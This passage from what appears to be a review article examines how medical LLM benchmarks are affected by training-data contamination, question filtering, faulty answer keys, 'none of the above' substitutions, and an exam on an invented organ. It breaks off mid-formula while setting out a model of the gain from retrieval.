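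Rewording had a similar effect on questions about dated news events from Wikipedia. After a model reworded the questions without changing the answers or options, GPT-4o-mini's drop shrank from 7.6 points to 5.0, and GPT-4's drop of 1.0 became a gain of 2.8.

To see why, the researchers took 40 papers known to be in OLMo 2's training data and estimated which training documents had most influenced its response to each question. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of model-written ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that a source in the training data can have little influence on a model's response when the question uses different words.

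A flat result is therefore more informative for *PersianMedQA*, which kept the original exam wording, than for a set of rewritten questions. A flat result on rewritten questions cannot show that their sources were absent from the training data, as Zhang, Dev and colleagues say of their own results.

Researchers can strengthen a date comparison by also counting how many copies of each question are online. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) counted how often coding problems appeared on GitHub and controlled for their difficulty. GPT models did better on problems that appeared more often, but only if the problems were published before the training cutoff. If widely copied problems were simply easier, the models should have had the same advantage on those published after the cutoff. Medical researchers could do the same with copies of exam questions on study websites.

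### When new questions are not new

Mistakes about dates usually make a drop in scores look smaller. If examiners reused old questions for 30% of a "new" exam, and those questions leaked as much as the other old ones, a true drop of ten points will appear as seven. Placing the training cutoff too early or too late also shrinks the apparent drop, because an early cutoff counts some questions the model could have trained on as new, and a late one counts some it couldn't have trained on as old.

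Training cutoffs are often uncertain. *LiveMedBench* used the release date for models whose developers had not disclosed a cutoff. This keeps cases the model may have trained on out of the newer group, but puts some unseen cases in the older one. Wu and colleagues used one approximate cutoff for the first five models they tested and another for the remaining seven. Developers may also add data from after the stated cutoff in later training. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* suggests that GPT-3.5 Turbo may have trained on more problems from after its cutoff than GPT-4 had.

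If newer questions test old facts in new wording, a model may score about the same on questions written before and after its training cutoff. That would be good evidence that the model did not need to have seen the questions, but not that it reasoned about the patients, since it could have recalled the facts.

Wu and colleagues' test has the opposite problem, because its newer questions depend on facts that changed after the cutoff. A model that gives the old fact may be out of date, so a lower score on those questions does not show that the older ones had leaked.

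Question sets also stop counting as new when later models are trained, and MedBullets was already too old for Llama 3 in the paper that introduced it. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, notes that researchers can sometimes detect contamination but cannot undo it, and that the risk grows as a public benchmark ages. Its developers release only examples and keep the test questions private, which keeps them off the web but prevents outsiders from checking them for errors.

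Wang and colleagues instead plan to replace the whole *LiveClin* set every January and July. They estimate that developers finish collecting training data about six to eight months before releasing a model, so each set would stay useful for about that long. Each update would take 11 days and cost about $53,500, mostly for quality checks that include review by physicians.

Replacing the questions means that a model's score on the January set is not directly comparable with another model's score on the July set. Wang and colleagues therefore retest existing models at each update. Those older models can also serve as the comparison group, since their training data has not changed and any change in their scores reflects the questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend a similar schedule for medical benchmarks, with some questions kept private and separate scores for those that appeared after each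 model's training cutoff.

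## How to make questions semantically harder, and what that measures

Writing new questions every few months is expensive, so researchers often take existing questions and make them harder. MedDDx adds distractors close in meaning to the correct answer. MedicalAgentsBench keeps only questions that most models miss, and MedXpertQA combines filtering with rewriting and extra options. Models score lower on all three than on MedQA, but a lower score can come from finer distinctions, longer reasoning, obscure facts or faulty answer keys.

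### Adding close distractors

Su and colleagues built MedDDx from the STaRK-Prime test questions that have a single correct answer. They used an OpenAI model to turn each entity into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then found the three entities closest to each answer by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical embeddings and lower for less similar ones.

A question counts as Expert if the standard deviation of its similarities is below 0.02, Intermediate if it is 0.02 to 0.04, and Basic if it is higher. But the standard deviation measures how much the similarities differ from one another, not how high they are. The table shows this rule applied to three invented questions.

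| Similarity of the distractors to the answer | Standard deviation of these three | Grade | Standard deviation with the answer included | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.94, 0.93 | 0.008 | Expert | 0.027 | Intermediate |
| 0.70, 0.69, 0.68 | 0.008 | Expert | 0.134 | Basic |
| 0.99, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.058 | Basic | 0.063 | Basic |

The table has two versions because the paper's wording is ambiguous. The appendix describes similarities "between the correct answer and the other three candidates", which gives three numbers. On that reading, the grade depends on how even the similarities are, not how high, so the first two questions get the same grade although the distractors in the first are much closer to the answer.

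The main text refers instead to similarities between the "answer candidates and the correct answer", and elsewhere the paper counts the correct answer as one of the candidates. Its similarity to itself is 1. If the calculation includes that value, distractors far from the correct answer raise the standard deviation, and the grade mostly tracks how close the distractors are to the correct answer after all.

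The share of Basic questions fits this second reading better. In a large database, an entity's three nearest neighbours usually have similar scores, so a spread above 0.04 among them should be rare, yet 27% of the questions are Basic. Anyone who relies on the grades should recompute them to confirm this.

The third question shows a problem with both versions. One distractor is almost identical to the answer, which could make the question very hard, but the other two are less similar and lower the average enough to put the question in Basic. Reporting the closest distractor's similarity alongside the average would describe such a question better.

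### Whether the grades order difficulty

If the grades track difficulty, accuracy should fall from Basic to Intermediate to Expert. Su and colleagues tested this with small models from 2023 and 2024, first with the options visible. In a second test, the model wrote an answer without seeing the options, then picked the option closest to its answer. Guessing would score 25% in both tests. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the models.

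| Model | Basic | Intermediate | Expert | Basic, options hidden at first | Intermediate, hidden | Expert, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.4 | 36.8 | 30.6 | 32.2 | 28.9 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.8 | 31.9 | 30.6 | 34.3 | 31.4 | 31.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 41.2 | 35.6 | 37.5 | 24.9 | 22.8 | 27.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 28.6 | 33.8 | 31.7 | 19.0 | 12.3 | 15.3 |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 8.7 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 24.9 | 19.1 | 23.2 |

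With the options visible, the three best models in the table scored higher on Basic questions than on the rest. The evidence for a difference between Intermediate and Expert is much weaker. Llama 3 8B lost 10.9 points from Basic to Intermediate, about four standard errors, but only 1.3 more at Expert. Mistral 7B gained 1.9 points at Expert, which chance could easily produce with only 245 questions. Llama 3.1 8B gives the best support for three separate levels, but its drop from Intermediate to Expert is slightly under two standard errors. Several of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, which included GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3, did better on Expert than on Basic.

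Su and colleagues also found that reordering the answer options shifted accuracy by an average of 8.4% for Llama 3 8B and 16.0% for Llama 3.1 8B across their question sets. For these models, the position of the correct answer could affect accuracy about as much as the grade of the question.

PMC-LLaMA's scores of 8% to 9% can't be due to a lack of medical knowledge, because random guessing would score about 25%. The grading program probably found no usable letter in most of the model's outputs. In the second test, which added a step to match the answer to an option, PMC-LLaMA's scores rose to between 19% and 25%, while those of another medical model, Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B, fell from about 23% to under 2%. Scores like these mostly measure whether a model follows the answer format, so they aren't evidence about the grades.

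When the options were hidden at first, Llama 3 8B's drop from Basic to Expert shrank from 12.2 points to 2.6, and Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B did slightly better on Expert than on Basic. This suggests that the Expert stems are no harder than the Basic ones, and that seeing the options helps the models more on Basic questions. The evidence is weak because all these scores are close to 25%, which leaves little room for a gap.

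### Filtering, rewriting and extra options

Zuo and colleagues collected 26,675 text questions for MedXpertQA and kept fewer than a tenth of them:

1. They used records of how people had answered to remove easier questions, which left 5,013.
2. They removed questions that models found easy, which left 2,612.
3. They removed near-duplicates, which left 2,578.
4. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reworded the questions, dropped distractors that few people had chosen, and wrote new ones to bring the total to ten options.
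5. Licensed physicians reviewed the results, corrected most of the errors they found and deleted the other faulty questions, which left 2,455.

The human filter uses the Brier score, which compares the share of people who chose each option with the answer key:

*B* = (1/*N*) × Σ (*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*)²

Here *N* is the number of options, *yᵢ* is 1 for the option marked correct and 0 for the others, and *ŷᵢ* is the share of people who chose option *i*. A higher score means a harder question. Suppose 40% of people answer each of two four-option questions correctly. If the rest split evenly among the three wrong options on the first question, its score is 0.12. If 50% choose the same wrong option on the second question and 5% choose each of the other two, its score is about 0.15.

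Zuo and colleagues prefer this to plain accuracy because it takes every option into account. It picks out questions with one very tempting distractor. But many people also choose the same "wrong" option when the answer key is wrong, so the filter tends to select those questions too.

Extra options lower scores even if they require no new medical knowledge, because lucky guesses become rarer and each new distractor is another chance to make a mistake. The physicians also found that 399 of the rewritten text questions, about 15%, had new distractors that did not fit the question. Su and colleagues describe no comparable expert review of the MedDDx distractors.

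The human baseline for MedXpertQA also needs to be interpreted with care. Medical students and trainees preparing for licensing exams scored 42.6% on the text questions, but they answered the versions from before the rewriting. Zuo and colleagues expect the changes to have had little effect on human accuracy, which seems doubtful because they included several new distractors. The score is also low partly because the team chose questions that people had found hard.

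### Keeping the questions that models miss

For MedicalAgentsBench, Shao and colleagues ran ten models on eight existing question sets and selected from the questions that fewer than half the models answered correctly, favouring those that need several steps of reasoning. The final 862 questions include 100 each from MedQA, PubMedQA and MedMCQA, 200 from MedXpertQA and 89 from MedBullets.

GPT-4o fell from 88.2% on the full MedQA test set to 32.2% on the selected questions, and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 93.0% to 52.9%. Shao and colleagues take this as confirmation that the selected questions demand deeper reasoning. But scores would fall on any questions selected because models failed them, whatever the reason for the failures.

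The PubMedQA results show that selection alone can push scores below chance. All ten models scored between 8.8% and 16.2% on the hard PubMedQA questions, although guessing among "yes", "no" and "maybe" would earn about 33%. The models consistently chose answers marked wrong in the key rather than guessing, and Shao and colleagues had selected the questions largely for that reason.

### Why the filter models lose out

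Selecting questions because certain models got them wrong is unfair to those models. Suppose models A and B each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 550 of those are the same questions. If a researcher keeps only the 300 questions that A missed, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although neither model is better than the other. In practice, A would answer some of them correctly on a second attempt because its answers vary from run to run, but B would still have an unfair lead.

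MedXpertQA may contain a mild case of this. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that helped filter the questions later scored 21.3% on them, while DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, which did not help filter them, scored 24.2% and 24.5%. Shao and colleagues found that the same three models scored within about two points of one another on the full MedQA test set. But an earlier version of GPT-4o also helped with the filtering, and GPT-4o still scored 30.4%, the highest of any model not trained for extended reasoning. The filtering may have lowered the scores of the models involved by a few points without determining the ranking.

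MedicalAgentsBench uses the same ten models both to select its hard questions and in its main comparison. A question counts as hard when most of the models answer it wrong, which favours models whose mistakes differ from the others'. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku on the full MedMCQA set (68.7% to 63.0%) but lower on the hard questions from that set (9.8% to 22.7%). There are 100 of these hard questions and many pairs of models to compare, so one such reversal could be chance.

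Shao and colleagues acknowledge the circularity and tried to limit it by using models of different kinds and having people check how much reasoning the questions need. A more direct remedy is to filter the questions with one group of models and compare a different group on those that remain.

### How filtering collects faulty keys

A model that knows the right answer to a question will get it "wrong" if the key is mistaken. Filtering by failure therefore keeps nearly all the questions with wrong keys while discarding most of the sound ones. If *e* is the share of wrong keys in the original set and *m* is the share of sound questions that the filter models miss, then

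share of wrong keys after filtering ≈ *e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*) × *m*)

Suppose 3% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, and a filter keeps only the questions that models miss. If the models miss 10% of the sound questions and all of the wrongly keyed ones, about 24% of the remaining questions will have wrong keys. If they miss only 2% of the sound questions, the figure rises to about 61%. Filtering with better models therefore increases the share of wrong keys, unless someone checks the keys afterwards.

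Nananukul and Kejriwal provide the best evidence of how this works on real medical questions. They had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the 107 questions that all twelve main models had missed and, for comparison, the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed and a random 60 that all twelve had solved. Claude answered each question itself before rating the published key, without knowing which group the question came from or how other models had answered. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, then examined all 136 of Claude's flags and upheld 125.

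| Questions | Audited | Keys flagged | Wrong | Outdated | Another option equally defensible | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 65 | 18 | 1 | 22 | 24 |
| Leading four models disagree | 445 | 60 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 39 |
| Solved by all twelve models | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From the formula, we would expect the contrast between 65 of 107 and none of 60. One flawed MedMCQA question refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't contain. A PubMedQA question asks whether the Barthel index, which measures how well someone manages daily tasks, is adequate on its own for measuring outcome after a stroke. The keyed answer is "yes", but all twelve models answered "no".

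The contrast probably overstates the problem because the auditor is also a language model. If it shares the other models' mistakes, it will reject correct keys on questions they all missed and accept wrong keys on questions where their answers all matched the key. In 45 cases, at least eight models agreed on an answer other than the key, and the auditor chose it too. This could mean that the models are right or that they all learned the same error. The auditor also judged only 18 of the 107 keys plainly wrong. Most of its other flags concerned questions with more than one reasonable answer.

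Faulty answer keys have little effect on how models compare on the full question sets. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed all 125 flagged questions, every model gained two to three points, and the ranking changed only between two DeepSeek models that had been tied. Faulty keys are a bigger problem in a new benchmark built from the questions models got wrong.

For MedicalAgentsBench, medical students reviewed the questions and removed 21 candidates: five with wrong answers, five with too little clinical context and 11 with little clinical relevance. That is few compared with the audit's results. This may be partly because MedicalAgentsBench includes questions that some models answered correctly, which are less likely to have faulty answer keys. The students also removed a question only if at least two of them agreed on the problem. The very low PubMedQA scores suggest that some doubtful keys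 remain.

Wrong answer keys can also help detect memorisation, because a model that has memorised the published answers should reproduce the wrong ones too. The audit found 18 wrong keys among questions that every model missed but only four among questions that split the leading models. This is some evidence that the models were not reproducing memorised answers, but it is only modest, because the audit left out about 2,500 questions, and some of those may have wrong keys that the models did reproduce.

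### What the added difficulty consists of

Some harder questions do test finer medical knowledge. MedDDx has an Intermediate question about which drug treats both a parasitic worm infection and eosinophilic pneumonia, a type of lung inflammation. All four options are anti-worm drugs, so knowing the drug class is not enough. A specialist might know that doctors use one of them, diethylcarbamazine, for a form of eosinophilic pneumonia caused by worms.

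In the Expert question about the pericardium and the thalamus, by contrast, a doctor would have no reason to know which of the four ADH genes is active in one but not the other, and could not reason it out from the stem. Questions like this measure whether a model has encountered an obscure fact. They can be useful for testing whether a system can look something up, but they are a poor test of clinical reasoning. Although the name MedDDx refers to differential diagnosis, none of the three sample questions in the paper's appendix describes a patient.

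Using distractors that closely resemble the answer can also introduce errors into the answer key. Su and colleagues note that knowledge graphs often have gaps, so a missing fact may still be true. Closely related genes or drugs are likely to share properties, so the entity most similar to the answer may also be correct, even though the database doesn't record it.

Longer reasoning explains some of the difficulty in the exam-based sets. Four medical students rated 90 questions from the full sets behind MedicalAgentsBench and 90 from its hard selection by how many separate inferences each required, on a scale from 1 to 5. Many questions in the full sets, especially those from MMLU, needed only recall or a single step, while more of the hard questions were rated 4 or 5. The students agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But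 the check included only ten hard questions from each source, and Shao and colleagues had already favoured multi-step questions when selecting the hard set.

On MedXpertQA's text questions, DeepSeek-V3 scored 24.2%, while DeepSeek-R1, a version of it trained to reason at length, scored 37.8%. This suggests that obscure facts and wrong answer keys are not the only sources of difficulty, since longer reasoning should help much less with those. Zuo and colleagues also had GPT-4o label each question as mainly testing reasoning or mainly testing understanding, which includes factual knowledge. The gain was 14.0 points on the reasoning questions and 12.4 on the others. Longer reasoning evidently helps with both, so the labels do not separate reasoning from knowledge very cleanly.

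### Whether difficulty lowers leakage

All three benchmarks start from public material, so none of these methods makes a model less likely to have been trained on the original questions. New distractors also don't stop a model from using a remembered answer.

Keeping only the questions that a set of models answered wrongly helps more, but mainly when testing those same models. Their scores on the remaining questions depend little on memorised answers, whereas later models may have trained on these questions.

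Making questions harder therefore does not by itself reduce leakage, and it can make the consequences of a leak worse, as it did in Wei and colleagues' simulations. A low score on a hard set is some evidence that a model has not memorised the answers. A high score is no less vulnerable to leakage than a high score on MedQA, and it is more suspect if many of the answers in the key are wrong.

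## How to change the questions so that memory stops helping

Researchers can keep memory from helping by altering a known question so that the remembered answer is no longer an option, or by writing questions about an invented subject that no model has read about. Making a question harder isn't enough, because a model can still remember its answer. Accuracy falls on altered questions, often by a lot. Leaked questions seem to explain only a small part of these falls, though researchers often conclude from a fall that the model had been relying on memory.

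### Taking the correct option away

The best-known medical experiment of this kind is reported in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). It replaced the correct option in each of 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", which is then the right answer as long as all the remaining options are wrong. A clinician checked every altered question and confirmed this for 68 of them. Six models then answered those 68 questions in both forms, reasoning step by step each time.

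| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that both forms require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that reasons should do equally well on both, and a drop suggests pattern matching. The press put it more strongly. The Decoder's headline was *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, although the article adds that the models may have reasoning skills they can't apply reliably.

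The test has only 68 questions, so the exact size of each drop is uncertain. DeepSeek-R1's drop is a net loss of six questions, and its published 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points. The published intervals also seem to be wrong, because all their limits are multiples of 1/74, which suggests that they were calculated from a set of 74 questions, not the final 68.

The 32 rejected questions show a problem with the method. Medical exams usually ask for the best option, not the only acceptable one. If the best next step for a patient is missing, the second-best may be a reasonable answer, and "none" may be wrong. A study that replaces options automatically will therefore count some sensible answers as errors.

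Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, did replace the options automatically, on a much larger scale and mostly outside medicine. A script removed questions whose options already included phrases such as "all of the above". This left 13,346 questions from MMLU and 950 from UNED-Access 2024, a set of Spanish university-entrance questions that had never been public. The table gives percentage accuracy in each set's original language for six of the sixteen models, along with the mean for all sixteen.

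| Model | MMLU (public), original | MMLU, replaced | UNED (private), original | UNED, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89 | 65 | 93 | 79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 72 | 60 | 77 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 | 84 | 69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 | 89 | 62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78 | 30 | 77 | 41 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 9 | 68 | 10 |
| Mean of sixteen | 66 | 30 | 69 | 38 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9% on MMLU, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Losing access to a remembered answer can't explain this, because a model that remembered nothing would still score near chance. The model must have been avoiding "none". A likely reason, suggested by Sánchez Salido and colleagues, is that it learned from ordinary exams, where that option is common but seldom correct.

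### What a drop can show

The main objection to these studies is that the altered questions are harder and less familiar, so a drop in scores does not prove memorisation. A model can answer an original question by choosing the most plausible of four options, but to answer the altered version it has to reject all three of the other options. A test-taker who can reject any one wrong option 90% of the time will reject all three only about 73% of the time, if the mistakes are independent. This would lower scores even on questions the model had never seen.

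Steady accuracy does not rule out memory either. In the example Bedi and colleagues print, the original answer is "Reassurance". A model that has memorized this answer could choose "none" because reassurance is missing from the options, without reasoning about the patient.

The best way to answer the objection is a difference-in-differences comparison, like the one for older and newer questions. Researchers make the same alteration to questions the model cannot have seen, and subtract the resulting drop in accuracy from the drop on public questions. The private UNED questions, which had almost certainly not leaked, make this possible. Mean accuracy fell by 35.6 points on MMLU and by 31.4 points on UNED, so memory of the public questions would account for only about four points of the drop. Even that estimate is uncertain, because the two sets cover different subjects at different levels.

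Sánchez Salido and colleagues place more weight on the difference. They treat the larger relative loss of accuracy on MMLU, an average of 57% compared with 50% on UNED, as a sign of contamination. They also say that models lost more accuracy on questions in their original language than on translations, as would happen if the models remembered the original wording. But the paper's averages show the opposite. The relative loss on MMLU was 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish, while on UNED it was 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English.

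Private questions rule out leakage but not pattern matching. A model may choose a diagnosis because its name often appears near the symptoms in medical texts, an approach that would fail once the familiar name was removed. This weakness in how the model uses ordinary knowledge could matter in a clinic, but it is not evidence that the model has seen the exam.

Two more controls would help. In both studies, "none" is the right answer to every altered question, so a model that always chose it would score 100%. Replacing a wrong option with "none" in some questions would test whether a model can tell when "none" is correct. Testing people on the original and altered questions would show how much harder the altered ones are, but neither study included human test-takers.

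A model may fail an altered question because it never knew the answer. To address this, Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, altered only questions that the models had already answered correctly, using samples of 100 from medical sets that included MedQA and MedBullets. When they replaced the correct option with "None of the above", all eight models still made many mistakes. They then removed that option and told the models to reply "none of the above" if nothing fitted. Most models did so less than 40% of the time. The medical content was the same in both versions, so the format of the question matters a great deal.

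Wen and colleagues also shuffled the options. The larger models mostly kept their answers, but the small ones often changed theirs. Wen and colleagues attribute the changes to memorised answers, but a preference for certain positions could also cause them. If a model favours option A, a sample of its correct answers will include many questions where A happened to be right, and shuffling will often move the right answer to another position. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the small models, was already sensitive to option order in Su and colleagues' tests.

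### How reasoning models fare

Models trained to reason at length lose the least when the correct option is removed. In Bedi and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-R1 lost 9 points and o3-mini lost 16, while the other four models lost between 26 and 38. In *None of the Others*, o3-mini and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest relative losses on both question sets in the original language. This makes sense if the altered task mainly requires checking each option, which long reasoning gives a model room to do.

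Wen and colleagues compared three reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning usually made the answers more consistent, but it could make them less consistent when "None of the above" appeared only in the instructions and not among the answer choices.

All the reasoning models in these three studies date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer ones would probably lose less, but the studies don't show how much less.

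### Restructuring a whole exam

Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, altered questions in several ways. Their collection has 38,431 questions from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists, some of them also in English. They found 26,077 that suited one of four alterations:

- Some questions list numbered statements and offer combinations such as "1 and 2" as options. The altered version removes the combinations, and the model must name exactly the true statements.
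- Others have options such as "answers A and B are correct". The altered version drops these, and the model must choose every correct option.
- In a third group, "none of the answers is correct" replaces the correct option.
- The rest make sense without options, so the model answers in its own words.

One of the paper's examples shows how much the combinations can help. It has three statements about complications of chemotherapy, and the options are "1 and 2", "all of the above", "1 and 3", "2 only" and "3 only". A candidate who knows only that statement 3 is false can eliminate three options. Both remaining options include statement 2, so the candidate only has to judge statement 1. Without the combinations, the candidate must judge all three statements, and the chance of guessing correctly falls from one in five to one in seven.

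The best of the 21 models, Qwen3.5-122B, lost about 28 points on the English exams and 31 on the Polish ones. These figures combine the first three alterations. The table shows the accuracy of four models, in per cent, on the English version of the final exam for medical graduates before and after each alteration.

| Model | Name the true statements | Choose every correct option | Correct option replaced |
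|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 84 → 63 | 82 → 51 | 89 → 57 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 82 → 56 | 81 → 38 | 86 → 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77 → 49 | 70 → 58 | 83 → 14 |
| MedGemma 27B | 70 → 14 | 67 → 25 | 76 → 14 |

Llama 3.3 70B was tested in both studies. Its score fell from 81% to 43% in Bedi and colleagues' study and from 83% to 14% in Lasik and colleagues'. Bedi and colleagues let the models reason in writing and had a clinician check the questions. Lasik and colleagues selected questions with an automatic text search and asked for only the answer, so the Qwen models, which can also reason at length, had no chance to do so. The Polish exams they used also have five options per question instead of four. Any of these differences could have enlarged the drop in their study, so its size may reflect the test procedure as much as the model.

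Some of the very low scores look like formatting failures. On the Polish version of the same exam, Gemma 3 12B scored 58% on the statement questions in their original multiple-choice form and 3% when it had to list the true statements. On the English version, its score fell only from 63% to 41%. The model did fairly well in Polish when it had options, so it probably gave its lists in a form that the scoring program could not use.

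When "none of the answers is correct" replaced the correct option, one small medical model, MediPhi, even improved on the Polish version, from 33% to 61%, but it fell from 63% to 20% on the English one. Lasik and colleagues attributed the rise to overfitting to the "none" option. This is why a test needs some questions where "none" is wrong.

There is little sign that leakage caused the losses. Lasik and colleagues gave six models the same kind of paraphrase quiz that Pokrywka and colleagues used, with questions from the 2015, 2020 and 2026 exams. The 2026 questions were too new to have leaked, yet their estimated contamination was no lower than that of the older questions. For Qwen3.5-35B, it was about 9% in 2015, 6% in 2020 and 10% in 2026. The reported quiz results do not include Qwen3.5-122B, the model whose losses were the main reported result.

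Lasik and colleagues also searched the web for questions from the 2023 graduate exam and the 2023 specialist exam. For the graduate exam, 36 of the 194 pages they retrieved contained both the question and its correct answer. For the specialist exam, none did. If remembered answers caused the drop, it should be smaller on the specialist exam. But Qwen3.5-122B lost 30.8 points on the Polish graduate exam and 31.5 on the specialist exam. Some other models lost more points on the graduate exam, where they had started with higher scores.

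The original scores can therefore mislead even if no question has leaked. A score of 84% on the statement questions overstates how well a model judges medical statements, because the answer options help it correct some of its mistakes.

Scores can also be too low because of how the prompt is written. An earlier version of the benchmark gave "Correct answer is B" as an example of the required format, and models tended to copy it. Lasik and colleagues removed the example and, where possible, restricted the output to valid answers. The average score of Meditron3-70B, a medical model, rose from 16.8% to 55.8% with no change to the model or the questions.

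### Withholding the options

Removing the answer options tests how much a model depends on them. It does not stop memory from helping, because a model that has memorized an answer can still produce it. The 31-point average fall in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study is therefore better evidence of dependence on the options than of leakage.

All twelve main models lost roughly 24 to 40 points. The two medically trained models lost the most, at 40.0 points for MedGemma 4B and 37.6 for MedGemma 27B. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the answer options. That would be worrying for anyone who chose a medical model for its exam results, but the evidence is weak because the two models belong to one family. On MedBullets alone, Qwen 3.5 9B lost the most, at 35.3 points, while MedGemma 4B lost 28.4, close to the average.

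The medical models may also have done less reasoning. According to the study's cost records, MedGemma 27B used about 180 tokens per question, including the question itself, when the options were missing. MedGemma 4B used about 205. The other ten models each used at least about 390, and Qwen 3.7 Plus used nearly 2,000. If the two providers count tokens the same way, the MedGemma models wrote little more than an answer, so their large drops could reflect a lack of written reasoning rather than a lack of knowledge.

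Answer options also make small models look closer to large ones. Each developer's larger model led its smaller one by an average of 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without them, and the gap widened for all six developers. A hospital choosing a small model to run on its own computers could overestimate the model if it looked only at multiple-choice scores.

Part of the overall drop could come from the grading, but Nananukul and Kejriwal's judge model did well in their checks. It accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the correct option word for word and rejected all 482 that repeated a wrong one. A veterinarian who reviewed 50 of its verdicts agreed with 49.

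The Polish study compared its judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with medical experts and found more disagreement. Of 743 answers, the judge accepted 270 and the experts accepted 220, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.65. Lasik and colleagues also examined cases where an expert had disagreed with a panel of other judge models. The experts tended to accept an answer based on a different but valid reading of the question, while the judge models usually rejected it because it didn't match the answer key.

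Some of the drop also comes from flawed questions. The Polish experts discarded 167 of 1,200 answers because the question was unclear or otherwise invalid. Even so, the best model in the Polish study averaged only 63% on open questions across the seven exams, and the study's judge seems to have graded slightly too leniently.

### An exam on an organ that does not exist

Inventing the subject removes both leakage and fact exposure. In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) built an exam on the Glianorex, an imaginary organ. A physician wrote a short account of its discovery, anatomy, hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then wrote four-option questions from it in the style of the US licensing exam. The two models produced 488 questions in English and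 translated them into French.

Fourteen models answered the questions without seeing the textbooks and averaged 63.8%. Two physicians who had recently taken at least one step of the US licensing exam tried 100 of the English questions, also without the textbooks. Each scored 27%, about what they would get by guessing. They rated the quality of the questions nearly 7 out of 7 but said the invented terms had forced them to guess.

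Griot and colleagues ran further tests on DeepSeek-V3 to find out where the models' points came from. It scored 70.1% on the full questions and 46.5% when it saw only the options. Guessing would score 25%, so the model kept nearly half of its advantage over chance without seeing the question. The options it chose were not significantly longer or shorter than the rest, so length was not the cue.

The model's written reasoning suggests that it used other cues. In one case, the reasoning included the rule that very specific answers are often correct when the other options are generic. In another, the model chose the option that seemed most like something an exam writer would construct. It also made up facts about the organ and applied facts about real autoimmune diseases to the fictional ones. If these cues guided its choices, they would explain how it could do well when given only the options.

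Some of this is reasoning from general medical knowledge, which doctors also do. A reader who sees that "Glianorexiditis" ends in "-itis" can infer an inflammation, and may then work out a sensible treatment from knowledge of other inflammatory diseases. But the two physicians had the same kind of knowledge and still scored no better than chance, so such reasoning probably doesn't explain most of the models' success.

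The way the exam was made may also help explain the gap between the models and the physicians. Language models wrote both the correct answers and the distractors, and other language models may detect small differences in style that people miss. GPT-4 Turbo was also tested on questions it had written. Griot and colleagues tried to limit these biases by using two models as writers, shuffling the options and having physicians check samples. They acknowledge that some bias may remain but doubt that it could explain the whole gap.

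The Glianorex result shows that models can exploit cues well enough to pass an exam on a subject they know nothing about. It doesn't show that a model could score 64% on MedQA by test-taking skill alone, because professional exam writers try to remove such cues and MedQA's distractors did not come from a language model. Researchers can investigate how many cues a real exam contains by giving models only its answer options.

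Some evidence suggests that the same skill helps on real exams. Models that scored higher on MedQA also tended to score higher on the English Glianorex questions, with MedQA scores accounting for about 60% of the variation in Glianorex scores. General ability could explain this, but the results for medical models are more suggestive. Meerkat, a general model that Kim and colleagues trained further on exam-style questions, beat the original model on the English questions but not on the French ones. It could not have learned anything about the Glianorex from that training, so the gain probably came from practice with English exam questions.

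Invented subjects can also help test augmentation, or giving a model outside information. Because the invented facts aren't in any model's training data, researchers can supply them and see whether the answers improve. Some have done this with invented drugs and diseases to test knowledge graphs.

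## How the question set changes the measured gain from retrieval and knowledge graphs

The same retrieval system can look useful on one set of medical questions and useless on another. The difference comes partly from whether the added source contains the information needed to answer the questions, and partly from how many the model can answer without it. Both leakage and ordinary medical knowledge affect that number.

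### A simple model of the gain

Suppose that each question turns on a single fact, and that a model answers correctly if it has the fact and guesses if it doesn't. The expected change in accuracy from augmentation is then

gain = (1 − *k*) × *r* × (1 − *g*) − *k* × *h*

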